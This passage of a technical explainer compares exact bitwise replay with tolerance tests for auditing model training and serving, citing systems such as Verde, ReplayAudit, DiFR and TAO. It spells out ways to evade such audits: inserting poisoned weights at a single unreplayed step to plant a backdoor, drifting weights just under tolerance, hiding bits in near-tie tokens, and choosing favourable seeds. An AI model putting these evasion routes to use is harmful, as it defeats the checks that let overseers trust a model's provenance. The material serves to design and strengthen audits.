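- Another puts the files of each source in order.
- The last puts the documents within each file in order.

None of them depends on the number of GPUs. The loader assigns the finished windows to the GPUs in turn, so with 48 GPUs, numbered from 0, GPU 5 gets windows 5, 53, 101 and so on. Small details can prevent an exact replay. For example, Python's built-in hash function gives different values each time a program starts, so the loader uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, to turn the sources' names into seeds.

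The gradients need a fixed order too. In the main part of the run, each GPU processes 24 windows per step in six groups of four. The cluster has six machines with eight GPUs each, and it adds the gradients in three stages:

1. Each GPU adds the gradients of its six groups, one after another.
2. Within a machine, the GPUs first exchange pieces of their gradients without adding anything. Each GPU then holds all eight versions of one piece, and adds them in order of GPU number.
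3. The machines combine their totals in pairs, and then combine the pairs. With six machines, this gives a group of four and a group of two, which they join last.

Even an average can differ in the last bit, because a CPU divides and rounds correctly while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal. OPEN-1B therefore multiplies by the same stored reciprocal everywhere.

An auditor's machine does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn. It processes the first GPU's six groups, then the second's, keeping a running total of the gradients for the eight GPUs of one machine. It stores that total before starting on the next machine. It adds the machines' totals as soon as they can be paired, as the tree-based kernels for tensor parallelism do. It therefore has to store only a few partial gradients at a time, and can move those waiting to be added to disk. After the last GPU, it updates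 the weights and compares the hash.

No single volunteer could replay the whole run in a reasonable time, so Donaghy and colleagues want many people to certify a few steps each. Anyone can expose a false alarm by replaying the same step. A false pass is harder to notice because an auditor could certify a step without running it. Each step would therefore need several independent auditors.

The team has tested part of this itself. The run stopped and restarted several times, repeating some steps after each restart, and the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the original hashes. Donaghy and colleagues report no outside audits and no replay times.

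All of them work at Gensyn, which sells the approach. Gensyn's *Verde* web page describes its network as a global free market for machine-learning computation. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* says its product Judge already uses Verde and RepOps, and its *Introducing REE* describes a reproducible way to run more than 40 open models. Auditors also depend on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. If RepOps contained an error that gave the same wrong bits on every chip, all the hashes would still match.

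### What OPEN-1B's reproducibility cost

The company's interest makes its cost figures more believable, because they are high. Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with compiled PyTorch in BF16, on the same model and the same data, with hashing turned off:

| Machines with eight H100s | PyTorch, tokens per second | Slowdown with 8-bit reproducible kernels | Slowdown with BF16 reproducible kernels | Time for gradient exchange, relative to NCCL |
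|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 6.8 times | 12.2 times | None needed |
| 2 | 534,000 | 6.5 times | 11.4 times | 1.13 times |
| 4 | 923,000 | 5.8 times | 10.1 times | 1.59 times |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 5.2 times | 8.8 times | 3.54 times |

The slowdown shrinks on more machines mainly because the network was slow. PyTorch finishes its calculations sooner than the reproducible kernels do, so it spends a larger share of each step waiting for data. On a faster network, the slowdown on six machines might stay closer to 6.8.

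The last column covers only the exchange of gradients between machines. NCCL's ring sends each machine a fraction of the data at a time, while the fixed pairing sends all of it in every round. The exchange is also slower on six machines than on four because six isn't a power of two, so the two leftover machines need extra rounds. On six machines, the exchange added about 2.6 seconds to each step.

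Hashing added about 6 seconds per step. On six machines that was 21% of the total time, partly because the program copied the state to the CPU and hashed it there. Donaghy and colleagues expect hashing on the GPU to remove nearly all of this overhead. The actual run included hashing and, at 169,400 tokens per second, was about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch on the same machines.

Verde reports a much lower overhead, 67%, measured against PyTorch in FP32 on one A100. A developer would otherwise use compiled BF16 training on H100s, which is much faster than that baseline.

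By the end of training, the model's loss was also about 0.2 nats higher than that of the BF16 version in PyTorch, so it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average (by the geometric mean). The cause is probably the 8-bit arithmetic, not the fixed order of addition. But reproducibility was the reason for using 8 bits, since reproducible BF16 would have been about 1.6 times slower still.

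The 8-bit format also made an early version of the training unstable. The model learned the spacing between the 8-bit values, and that spacing drifted until rounding errors swamped the weights. After about 2,000 steps, the gradient in the first layer had grown past 1,000. Stochastic rounding is the usual remedy for unstable low-precision training, but it would have required building a reproducible random number generator into the optimizer. The team instead recalculated the spacing from the weights at every step, which took about 2% of the step time.

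### The chance of finding a false step

An auditor who can't replay everything can replay a random sample, as in checks of inference. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random replays find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a 95% chance, k must be ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p. If 0.1% of the records are false, the exact formula gives 2,995 replays. This number hardly depends on the total number of records, so about 3,000 replays would be enough even for a provider with a billion chatbot replies.

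In a training run, p can be much smaller. The formula also assumes that the auditor may draw the same record twice, which wastes effort when the sample is a large part of the run. If N steps include m false ones and the auditor replays k different steps, the chance of finding a false one is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps from N. For a single false step this is simply k/N. The table applies it to OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps:

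| False steps | Steps to replay for a 95% chance | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76,910 | 95% |
| 5 | About 36,500 | 45% |
| 10 | About 21,000 | 26% |
| 81 (0.1%) | About 2,900 | 3.6% |

Sampling therefore works well against widespread cheating, such as a provider that skips a tenth of the training to save money, but poorly against a developer who wants to plant a small change, because one false step is enough. Instead of following the optimizer at that step, the developer could train a copy of the model elsewhere on a few poisoned examples, insert the resulting weights, and continue honestly. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that later steps can then pass their own checks, because the developer calculated them correctly from the altered state. An auditor who replayed 3,000 of OPEN-1B's steps would have only a 3.7% chance of finding the false one.

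A large jump in the weights might be visible in the checkpoints before and after it, but a small one could look like ordinary training. Someone has to repeat the whole run to be sure of finding a small jump. In Verde, a second company does this, and for OPEN-1B, a crowd of auditors would.

A large fine can deter cheating even when the auditor replays only a small sample of the run. Gensyn proposes that a verifier replay one randomly chosen stretch between checkpoints, with a fine for cheating that far exceeds the payment for the job. Suppose cheating gains G, the auditor catches it with probability f, and the fine is F. Cheating loses money on average if fF is greater than (1 − f)G. With a 1% chance of detection, the fine must be more than 99 times the gain. Cankaya considers a similar adversary, who obeys the rules only when detection is likely. A fine is less likely to deter someone who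 values a backdoor more than money, so for them the chance of detection would have to be high.

### Storage and computing for an auditor

OPEN-1B gives a rough idea of how much storage an auditor needs. For each parameter, a checkpoint holds a two-byte weight and two four-byte optimizer values, so one checkpoint is about 16 GB.

| Item | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Text for one step, at four bytes per token | 19 MB |
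| One 32-byte hash per GPU for every step | 124 MB |
| One checkpoint | 16 GB |
| All the training data, at four bytes per token | 1.8 TB |
| A checkpoint for every 100 steps | 13 TB |
| A checkpoint for every step | 1,300 TB |

One machine with eight H100s trained at 42,100 tokens per second without hashing. At an eighth of that speed, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a step from the main part of the run, 25 hours for the 100 steps between two checkpoints, and 880 days for the whole run. If 810 people each replayed one 100-step stretch on a single H100, they could finish most of the run in about a day. Stretches from the last tenth of the tokens would take about two days because their steps were twice as large. Consumer hardware would take longer. The full replay would take nearly seven times the computing that ordinary PyTorch would have needed to train the model.

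Random sampling takes more compute than the formula suggests because the checkpoints are far apart. To check the 70th step after a checkpoint, an auditor must also replay the 69 steps before it. Three thousand random steps would fall in nearly all of the 810 intervals between checkpoints, so checking them would require replaying almost three quarters of the run.

Replaying 30 complete stretches takes far less work. It also checks 3,000 steps, but needs only about a month on one H100. If 0.1% of the run's steps are false and scattered at random, this audit still has a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a developer who expects whole stretches to be replayed can put all 81 false steps in the same one, which lowers the chance to 30 in 810, or 3.7%.

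The auditor could use the published hashes to avoid this problem. After the auditor draws the 3,000 steps, the developer could regenerate and send the state just before each one. The auditor would check each state against its published hash and replay only that step. The auditor's work would also take about a month on one H100, however the false steps are arranged, but the developer would have to send 48 TB of data and redo much of its run.

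### ReplayAudit: choosing where to look

Xia, Xu and Wang built ReplayAudit to find more failing steps with fewer replays. It checks LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The provider reports the loss and the size of the weight update at every step, and seals these records with hashes before the auditor draws a sample. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these two values are, then takes about four fifths of the sample from the most unusual 15% and the rest from the remaining steps. The auditor uses the ranking only to choose the sample, and passes or fails each sampled step by replaying it exactly.

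In a test of the whole procedure, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps and planted a false loss report at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditing program sampled ten steps, including 35 and 51 but not 19. It passed the first seven and rejected step 35, where the recorded update size was 0 and the replayed one was 0.085. It stopped there, after about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Step 51 failed when the researchers checked it separately.

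They then measured how long audits took on a smaller model, again over 100 steps. For each kind of cheating, they chose the smallest sample with at least a 90% chance of including a false step:

| Cheating | Sample without ranking | Sample with ranking | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Learning rate four times too high at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
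| Updates skipped at 5 steps | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

Too high a learning rate makes an update unusually large, so the auditor can find it using the ranking. The skipped updates did not stand out, and most of the steps the auditor sampled were correct. The researchers also chose the sample sizes using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Since the provider writes the reports, it can make a false step look ordinary. When the researchers smoothed the reported numbers in a 200-step run, the auditor needed 92 samples with the ranking and 74 without it.

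The auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer, and has to see the data and the model. Under these conditions, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them matched bit for bit.

Training took the provider 13 to 79% longer than with ordinary BF16 kernels, and the overhead grew with text length. Deterministic kernels caused nearly all of this overhead. Hashing and recording added less than 1%, compared with 21% in OPEN-1B, probably because LoRA changes so few weights that there is little to hash.

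## Choosing between exact match and tolerance

An auditor who can't get identical bits has to decide how large a difference to allow. Auditors usually run the honest computation many times under acceptable conditions, measure how far the results differ, and set a threshold just above most of those differences. Any difference smaller than the threshold then passes, regardless of its cause.

Many real faults are so much larger than rounding errors that a tolerance test can catch them easily. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. When several companies served the open model Kimi K2, some of their versions made tool calls that were only 61 to 72% similar to those of a reference version. A bug at Anthropic, unnoticed for weeks, kept its models from choosing their most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

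### What can hide below the threshold

Sometimes no tolerance can separate faults from legitimate numerical differences. Chen put five plausible mistakes into an 8-bit kernel, such as truncating instead of rounding, and none changed an output number by more than one BF16 step. A tolerance of one step would miss all five, and a stricter test would reject correct kernels that differ by one step. Giving a kernel the wrong inputs, by contrast, changed some outputs by tens of thousands of steps.

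In training, small changes can also add up. Suppose an auditor replays every step from its recorded starting state and allows a difference of one unit per step. If ordinary rounding errors point in random directions, they add up to about √N units over N steps. A dishonest developer can push the weights by one unit in the same direction every time, for a total of N units. Over OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, that is about 285 times the total from ordinary rounding errors. Real training doesn't simply add errors, but a tolerance on each step gives no guarantee about the whole run.

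Model outputs can also carry hidden messages. When two tokens are nearly tied, a provider can pick either and attribute the choice to rounding. If 2% of tokens were near-ties, a 1,000-token reply could carry about 20 bits, and 13 replies could leak a 256-bit cryptographic key. Cankaya points out that statistical tests can limit this leakage but can't eliminate it.

### DiFR

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, compares the tokens a provider returned with the ones a trusted copy of the model would have chosen. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's raw score and taking the token with the highest total. Token-DiFR relies on a shared seed, which lets an auditor generate the same random numbers.

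The auditor runs the prompt and the finished reply through the model in a single pass. If the provider returned token p and the auditor's copy prefers token a, the gap at that position is

δ = (score(a) + T × noise(a)) − (score(p) + T × noise(p)),

where T is the temperature. The gap is zero if the tokens are the same. For example, suppose the auditor's totals are 20.30 for "Queens", 20.25 for "New" and 15.10 for "Brooklyn". If the provider returned "New", the gap is 0.05, which rounding could explain. If it returned "Brooklyn", the gap is 5.2, which rounding could not.

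The auditor caps very large gaps, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues collected about a million tokens for each setup. Their honest runs used A100 and H200 GPUs, with the model on one GPU or split across four. More than 98% of tokens matched the auditor's choice exactly. The table shows roughly how many tokens the test needed to separate altered setups from honest ones almost perfectly.

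| What the provider changed | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, mixed GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights instead of BF16 | 100 to 500 | A few thousand |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 | A few thousand |
| KV cache in 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | Detected reliably |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand at most | Not detected reliably |

The test also missed a simulated bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B that made the model choose at random between its two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Both changes became detectable when the auditor used the same GPUs and software as the provider, because the auditor's results then differed less from an honest provider's. An average that gave more weight to rare large gaps also helped.

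Someone also has to decide which differences count as honest. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, running the model in Hugging Face's Transformers instead of vLLM produced differences about as large as those from compressing the KV cache to 8 bits. The researchers left the Transformers runs out of their main honest set. Including them would have loosened the threshold enough for a provider to compress the cache without failing the check.

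The method adds no computation for the provider, which only has to share its seeds and sampling procedure. Auditing also takes little compute, since processing a reply is typically three to five times as fast as generating it. But the auditor needs the model's weights, and because the test averages over a whole batch of tokens, it can miss one altered reply among many unaltered ones.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal values. The provider compresses them with a random projection that the auditor can repeat, and sends a few numbers with the reply. The method detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens. However, it shows only that someone ran the right model on the text. A provider could write any text, run the model on it afterwards, and send correct values.

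### TAO

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for every operation in a model, using two kinds of limit. The first is the worst rounding error that the floating-point standard permits, calculated from the operation's inputs. The second is based on measurements of how much the operation's results differ across GPU models. For language models, the measured limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter.

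A provider posts a hash of the model, input and output, and anyone with enough computing power can rerun the request during a set period. If a challenger's output differs from the provider's by more than the measured limit, the two narrow the dispute to one operation, much as in Verde. A referee can check that operation against the worst-case limit. If that doesn't settle the dispute, a committee reruns the operation and votes using the measured limit. The vote works only if most committee members are honest.

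TAO added 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B running in FP32. Yao and colleagues also attacked their own system by adding small disturbances inside the model, designed to change the output while keeping every operation within its limit. No attack succeeded against the measured limits, even when the researchers tripled those limits, and no honest run failed. When they used only the worst-case limits, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. Small errors therefore seem harder to accumulate in a single reply than over a long training run.

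### Google's reproduction of Olmo 3

In training, a tolerance test can cover an entire run. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google retrained an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Google used its own training software, MaxText, on its TPU chips, whereas Ai2 had used PyTorch on GPUs. Google started from Ai2's initial weights and trained for about 5.93 trillion tokens and 1.41 million steps.

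The team aimed to match Ai2's results on held-out data, meaning text the model had not trained on, rather than match them bit for bit. At one point, Google's training loss looked good and its run seemed to be doing better than the original. Only the held-out tests revealed that a bug in the data loader had let the model memorize its training text.

The match also held despite differences in training. Google replaced Ai2's two-part learning-rate schedule with a single curve and used the publicly released version of the data mix. In a separate run, Amirkhanyan and colleagues started from different random weights, and the training loss still followed Ai2's closely for about 50,000 steps. They also tried an attention design with half as many heads, each twice the size, and its loss matched the original design's through 120 billion tokens.

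This was good news for Google, which wanted to know whether its software trains models properly. But it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know where a set of weights came from, because a test that can't detect a new learning-rate schedule is unlikely to detect a few poisoned documents.

Average scores can also hide large differences in particular areas. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) cites earlier classifier research in which nondeterminism alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% between identical runs, and accuracy on individual classes by up to 52.4%.

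When Google repeated part of its run on the same system, the results agreed far more closely than Google's run did with Ai2's. After a machine failed, the restarted run repeated 127 steps, and the logged loss was the same at every step, though this doesn't prove that every weight matched.

### Can developers get identical bits?

Exact match can replace tolerance only where developers can produce identical bits and afford to do so, auditors can reproduce those bits, and a match is enough to settle the claim.

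Developers can already get identical bits in a new training run on one cluster, and in serving if they pin the stack and log batch sizes. There is much less evidence that this works across vendors, since CertiSum's matching runs on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs lasted only 200 steps. Karvonen and colleagues accept that exact comparison is simple when the model, software and device are fixed, but they expect statistical tests to remain necessary because providers use many different GPUs and serving programs. They are probably right about ordinary BF16 models, at least for now.

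Models already trained without determinism are harder to audit. If the training used atomic additions, no one can recover the order in which they ran. The developer could train a replacement deterministically, but it would be a different model. An auditor can still replay short stretches between saved checkpoints and accept results that match within a tolerance. Any later fine-tuning can be deterministic, with the old weights as a declared input. Exact replay would then cover the fine-tuning but not the original training.

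Silent data corruption can make an honest run fail verification, and *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* notes that such hardware faults are often intermittent. If a replay doesn't match the record, a second replay on another machine can show whether the auditor's own chip was at fault. If both replays agree with each other but not with the record, the recorded step is wrong, but the auditor can't tell from the mismatch whether the cause was a bad chip or a dishonest developer.

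The developer could publish such a step as an exception, but one false step is enough to insert altered weights. Resuming from the last correct state is safer, but affordable only if someone finds the fault quickly. In a 90-day run costing $100 million, each day costs about $1.1 million, so a fault that goes unnoticed for a week costs nearly $8 million to undo. Developers who want auditors to accept only exact matches therefore need to replay some steps during training.

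A tolerance test would let many small faults through. This avoids the dispute, but the test would also let through deliberate changes of the same size.

### Can they afford it?

The table applies four overheads to a training run that would otherwise cost $100 million, assuming cost rises in proportion to running time. The figures for Megatron Core and CertiSum come from Rhyner and colleagues, and the figure for OPEN-1B comes from Donaghy and colleagues.

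| Overhead | System | Baseline | Extra cost | Ordinary training that $100 million would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Megatron Core | Nondeterministic training in 8-bit and 4-bit formats | $2 million | $98 million |
| 12% | CertiSum, lowest result on larger inputs | Similar 4-bit training with rounded sums | $12 million | $89 million |
| 60% | CertiSum, highest result on larger inputs | Similar 4-bit training with rounded sums | $60 million | $63 million |
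| 420% | OPEN-1B, six machines without hashing | Compiled PyTorch in BF16 | $420 million | $19 million |

The four overhead figures are for different guarantees. Megatron Core's 2% is for run-to-run determinism on one configuration. CertiSum and OPEN-1B also offer matching results on different types of chip.

The baselines differ too. Based on the comparison with BF16 on the larger inputs, a $100 million run might cost $81 million to $100 million with CertiSum, if 4-bit training gives a good enough model. OPEN-1B's figure leaves out hashing. With a hash at every step, as in the real run, the extra cost would be about $570 million.

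A developer with a fixed budget would have to train less because of the overhead. Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B on about a tenth as many tokens as the similar OLMo 2 1B, partly because their method was slow. OPEN-1B scores lower than OLMo 2 1B on benchmarks.

Easier debugging offsets some of the cost. Rhyner and colleagues name this benefit but do not measure it, and ByteDance reports faster debugging without saying how much money it saved. In the 90-day example, a 2% overhead equals 1.8 days of training, which a single serious bug could waste. A 12% overhead equals about 11 days, and a 60% overhead equals 54.

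OPEN-1B's schedule gives a rough idea of how much time developers might save. The project took 29.5 days, of which 27.8 went to training and the rest to failures and other engineering problems. If a $100 million project lost the same share of its time, it would lose about $6 million. Avoiding a third of that loss would offset a 2% overhead, but avoiding all of it would not offset a 12% overhead. A nondeterministic run might lose more, since OPEN-1B was already deterministic.

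Exact matching also saves an auditor from investigating harmless differences. Suppose an auditor tests 3,000 training steps with a tolerance that wrongly rejects 1% of honest ones. An honest run would produce about 30 false alarms, and if each costs $20,000 in staff and computer time to investigate, the total is $600,000. Avoiding that cost helps justify spending $2 million on determinism, but exact matching would have to prevent 600 false alarms to justify $12 million on these savings alone.

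Some of these investigations would also be inconclusive. If the original run was nondeterministic, repeating the step gives yet another result, and the auditor may still not know whether the difference was innocent. A developer facing a lawsuit or a regulator might pay far more than $20,000 to avoid that uncertainty.

An overhead of 2% therefore looks easy to justify on a large run, even for a developer who doesn't care about audits. At 12%, the developer needs another reason, such as having to move the run between vendors. Overheads of 60% or 420% make sense only if someone values the audit highly.

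The case for exact match is stronger in serving, because logging the conditions of each step barely slows a server, and designs whose results don't depend on batch size have become much faster.

### Can auditors repeat the computation?

An auditor can do without hardware invariance if the developer trained on a common GPU, because the auditor can rent the same type of GPU and run the archived software. This is probably the cheapest arrangement for a new run, since the developer needs only run-to-run determinism and a reduction order that a smaller machine can follow. It stops working when those GPUs become hard to find.

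Access to the data is often a bigger obstacle. Hatta explains that developers may be unable to share training text because it contains personal information or copyrighted work, or because they could legally collect it but not pass it on. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 Open Source AI Definition therefore requires only enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, which is not enough to replay a training step.

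Replaying a training step requires the original data, whether the auditor checks for an exact match or allows a tolerance. Held-out tests need only the finished model, but they can't show which documents it was trained on. An auditor could instead work inside the developer's facility under a confidentiality agreement and check the data there against hashes the developer published before training.

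An auditor may also lack the weights when a model is available only through a paid service. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tolerance test for this case. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. The auditor then sends questions that look like ordinary users' questions, and for each one the provider proves, without revealing the weights, how far its token scores were from those of a full-precision version.

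The method reduced throughput by only about 1%, because the provider has to produce proofs for only a small sample. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests to save money. Even if their test recognized only 1% of the false replies, about 3,000 questions would give a 95% chance of catching the provider. But a provider that altered the replies to one particular customer would probably escape detection.

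### Does a match settle the question?

An exact match shows that the developer followed the declared process, but someone still has to read or test the data to find out whether they are harmful. Donaghy and colleagues write that an audit of OPEN-1B doesn't remove the model's biases, but does show which data those biases could have come from.

A replay also repeats any bug in the software. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* describes wrong results from very large matrix products when PyTorch runs on Apple GPUs. The faults are deterministic and occur in 11 releases, so an exact replay would reproduce them.

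A developer can also choose a favorable seed or data order before the declared run begins. Trying 100 different orders for the last 1% of training takes about as much compute as one more full run. The developer could then publish whichever version had a desired property, such as a high benchmark score or a behavior the other versions lack. Every step would pass an exact replay, because the published order did produce the published weights.

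To prevent this, the developer could publish hashes of the data and code, then derive the seed from a public random number that nobody could have predicted. The developer might still abandon an unwanted result and start again with slightly different data. An auditor would need a record of all the developer's large training runs to notice that.

In serving, making results independent of the batch can hide undeclared work from an auditor. Cankaya considers agreements between rival countries to limit AI development, where one side might process undeclared work alongside declared requests. With ordinary kernels, the extra requests usually change the rounding, so an exact replay with the declared batch size fails. With batch-invariant kernels, the declared replies keep the same bits, so the replay doesn't detect the extra work. He suggests that such an agreement could require kernels whose results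 depend on the batch.

An exact match is therefore enough to show that particular inputs and code produced a particular output, which a tolerance check can't do when the suspected change is small. But an auditor worried about harmful data, repeated attempts or undeclared work also needs other evidence.

### Screening by tolerance, settling by exact replay

An auditor can screen many records with a tolerance test and use exact replay only for the suspicious ones. This saves work when exact replay is slow or needs rare hardware.

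The server in the earlier logging example answers about 260,000 requests a day. An auditor could use Token-DiFR to screen 10,000 replies of 600 tokens each, in 1,000 groups of ten. At a few dollars per million tokens, screening these 6 million tokens would cost perhaps $20. If the test wrongly flags 1% of honest groups, the auditor has to replay only those ten groups, or 100 replies, exactly. An honest provider with a complete log would match on all 100, leaving no rounding differences to dispute.

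However, a small change may never reach the exact stage, so the auditor also has to choose some replies at random and replay them exactly, whether or not they look suspicious. This random sample is the only protection against changes below the tolerance, while the screen covers larger and more common ones.

Exact replay could also replace the committee vote in TAO. Once the two sides have narrowed a dispute to one operation, a referee could rerun it on the provider's recorded inputs, using a software simulation of the provider's GPU. Simulation is far too slow for routine checks of whole models, but a single large matrix product takes less than a minute on a desktop processor. The provider could keep its fast kernels, as long as they use no atomic additions and the referee knows the order in which they add numbers. Small changes that nobody disputes would still pass.

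For training, an auditor whose chips differ from the developer's could replay many steps and compare the results within a tolerance, then send the most suspicious steps and a random sample to someone with the original GPU model for an exact-match check. The developer would still need deterministic kernels and a state hash for every step.

### Which test to use

| Situation | Best available test | What the developer or provider must supply | What can still go unnoticed |
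|---|---|---|---|
| New training run, checked on the developer's own cluster | Exact match, with some replays during the run | Deterministic kernels, checkpoints and state hashes | Harmful data, a chosen seed or order, false steps that nobody replays |
| The same run, checked on the same chip model elsewhere | Exact match | The above, plus archived software, access to the data and a reduction order that works on the auditor's machine | The same |
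| Training checked on another vendor's chips | Exact match if the run used a method such as CertiSum or RepOps on chips it supports. Otherwise a tolerance screen, with exact replay of disputed and random steps on the original chip model | A hardware-invariant method from the start, or access to the original chips | After a tolerance screen, small changes in steps outside the random sample |
| Serving, with access to the weights | Token-DiFR for many replies, then exact replay of flagged and random ones | Seeds, a pinned stack and a log of batch sizes, or batch-invariant kernels | Small or rare changes outside the random sample |
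| Serving, without access to the weights | A tolerance test with cryptographic proofs, as Guo and colleagues propose | A commitment to the model, and proofs for sampled replies | Changes to a small share of replies |
| Model already trained without determinism | Held-out tests and tolerance replays between checkpoints, with exact match for any new fine-tuning | Checkpoints, data and code | Small changes in the original training, including a backdoor |
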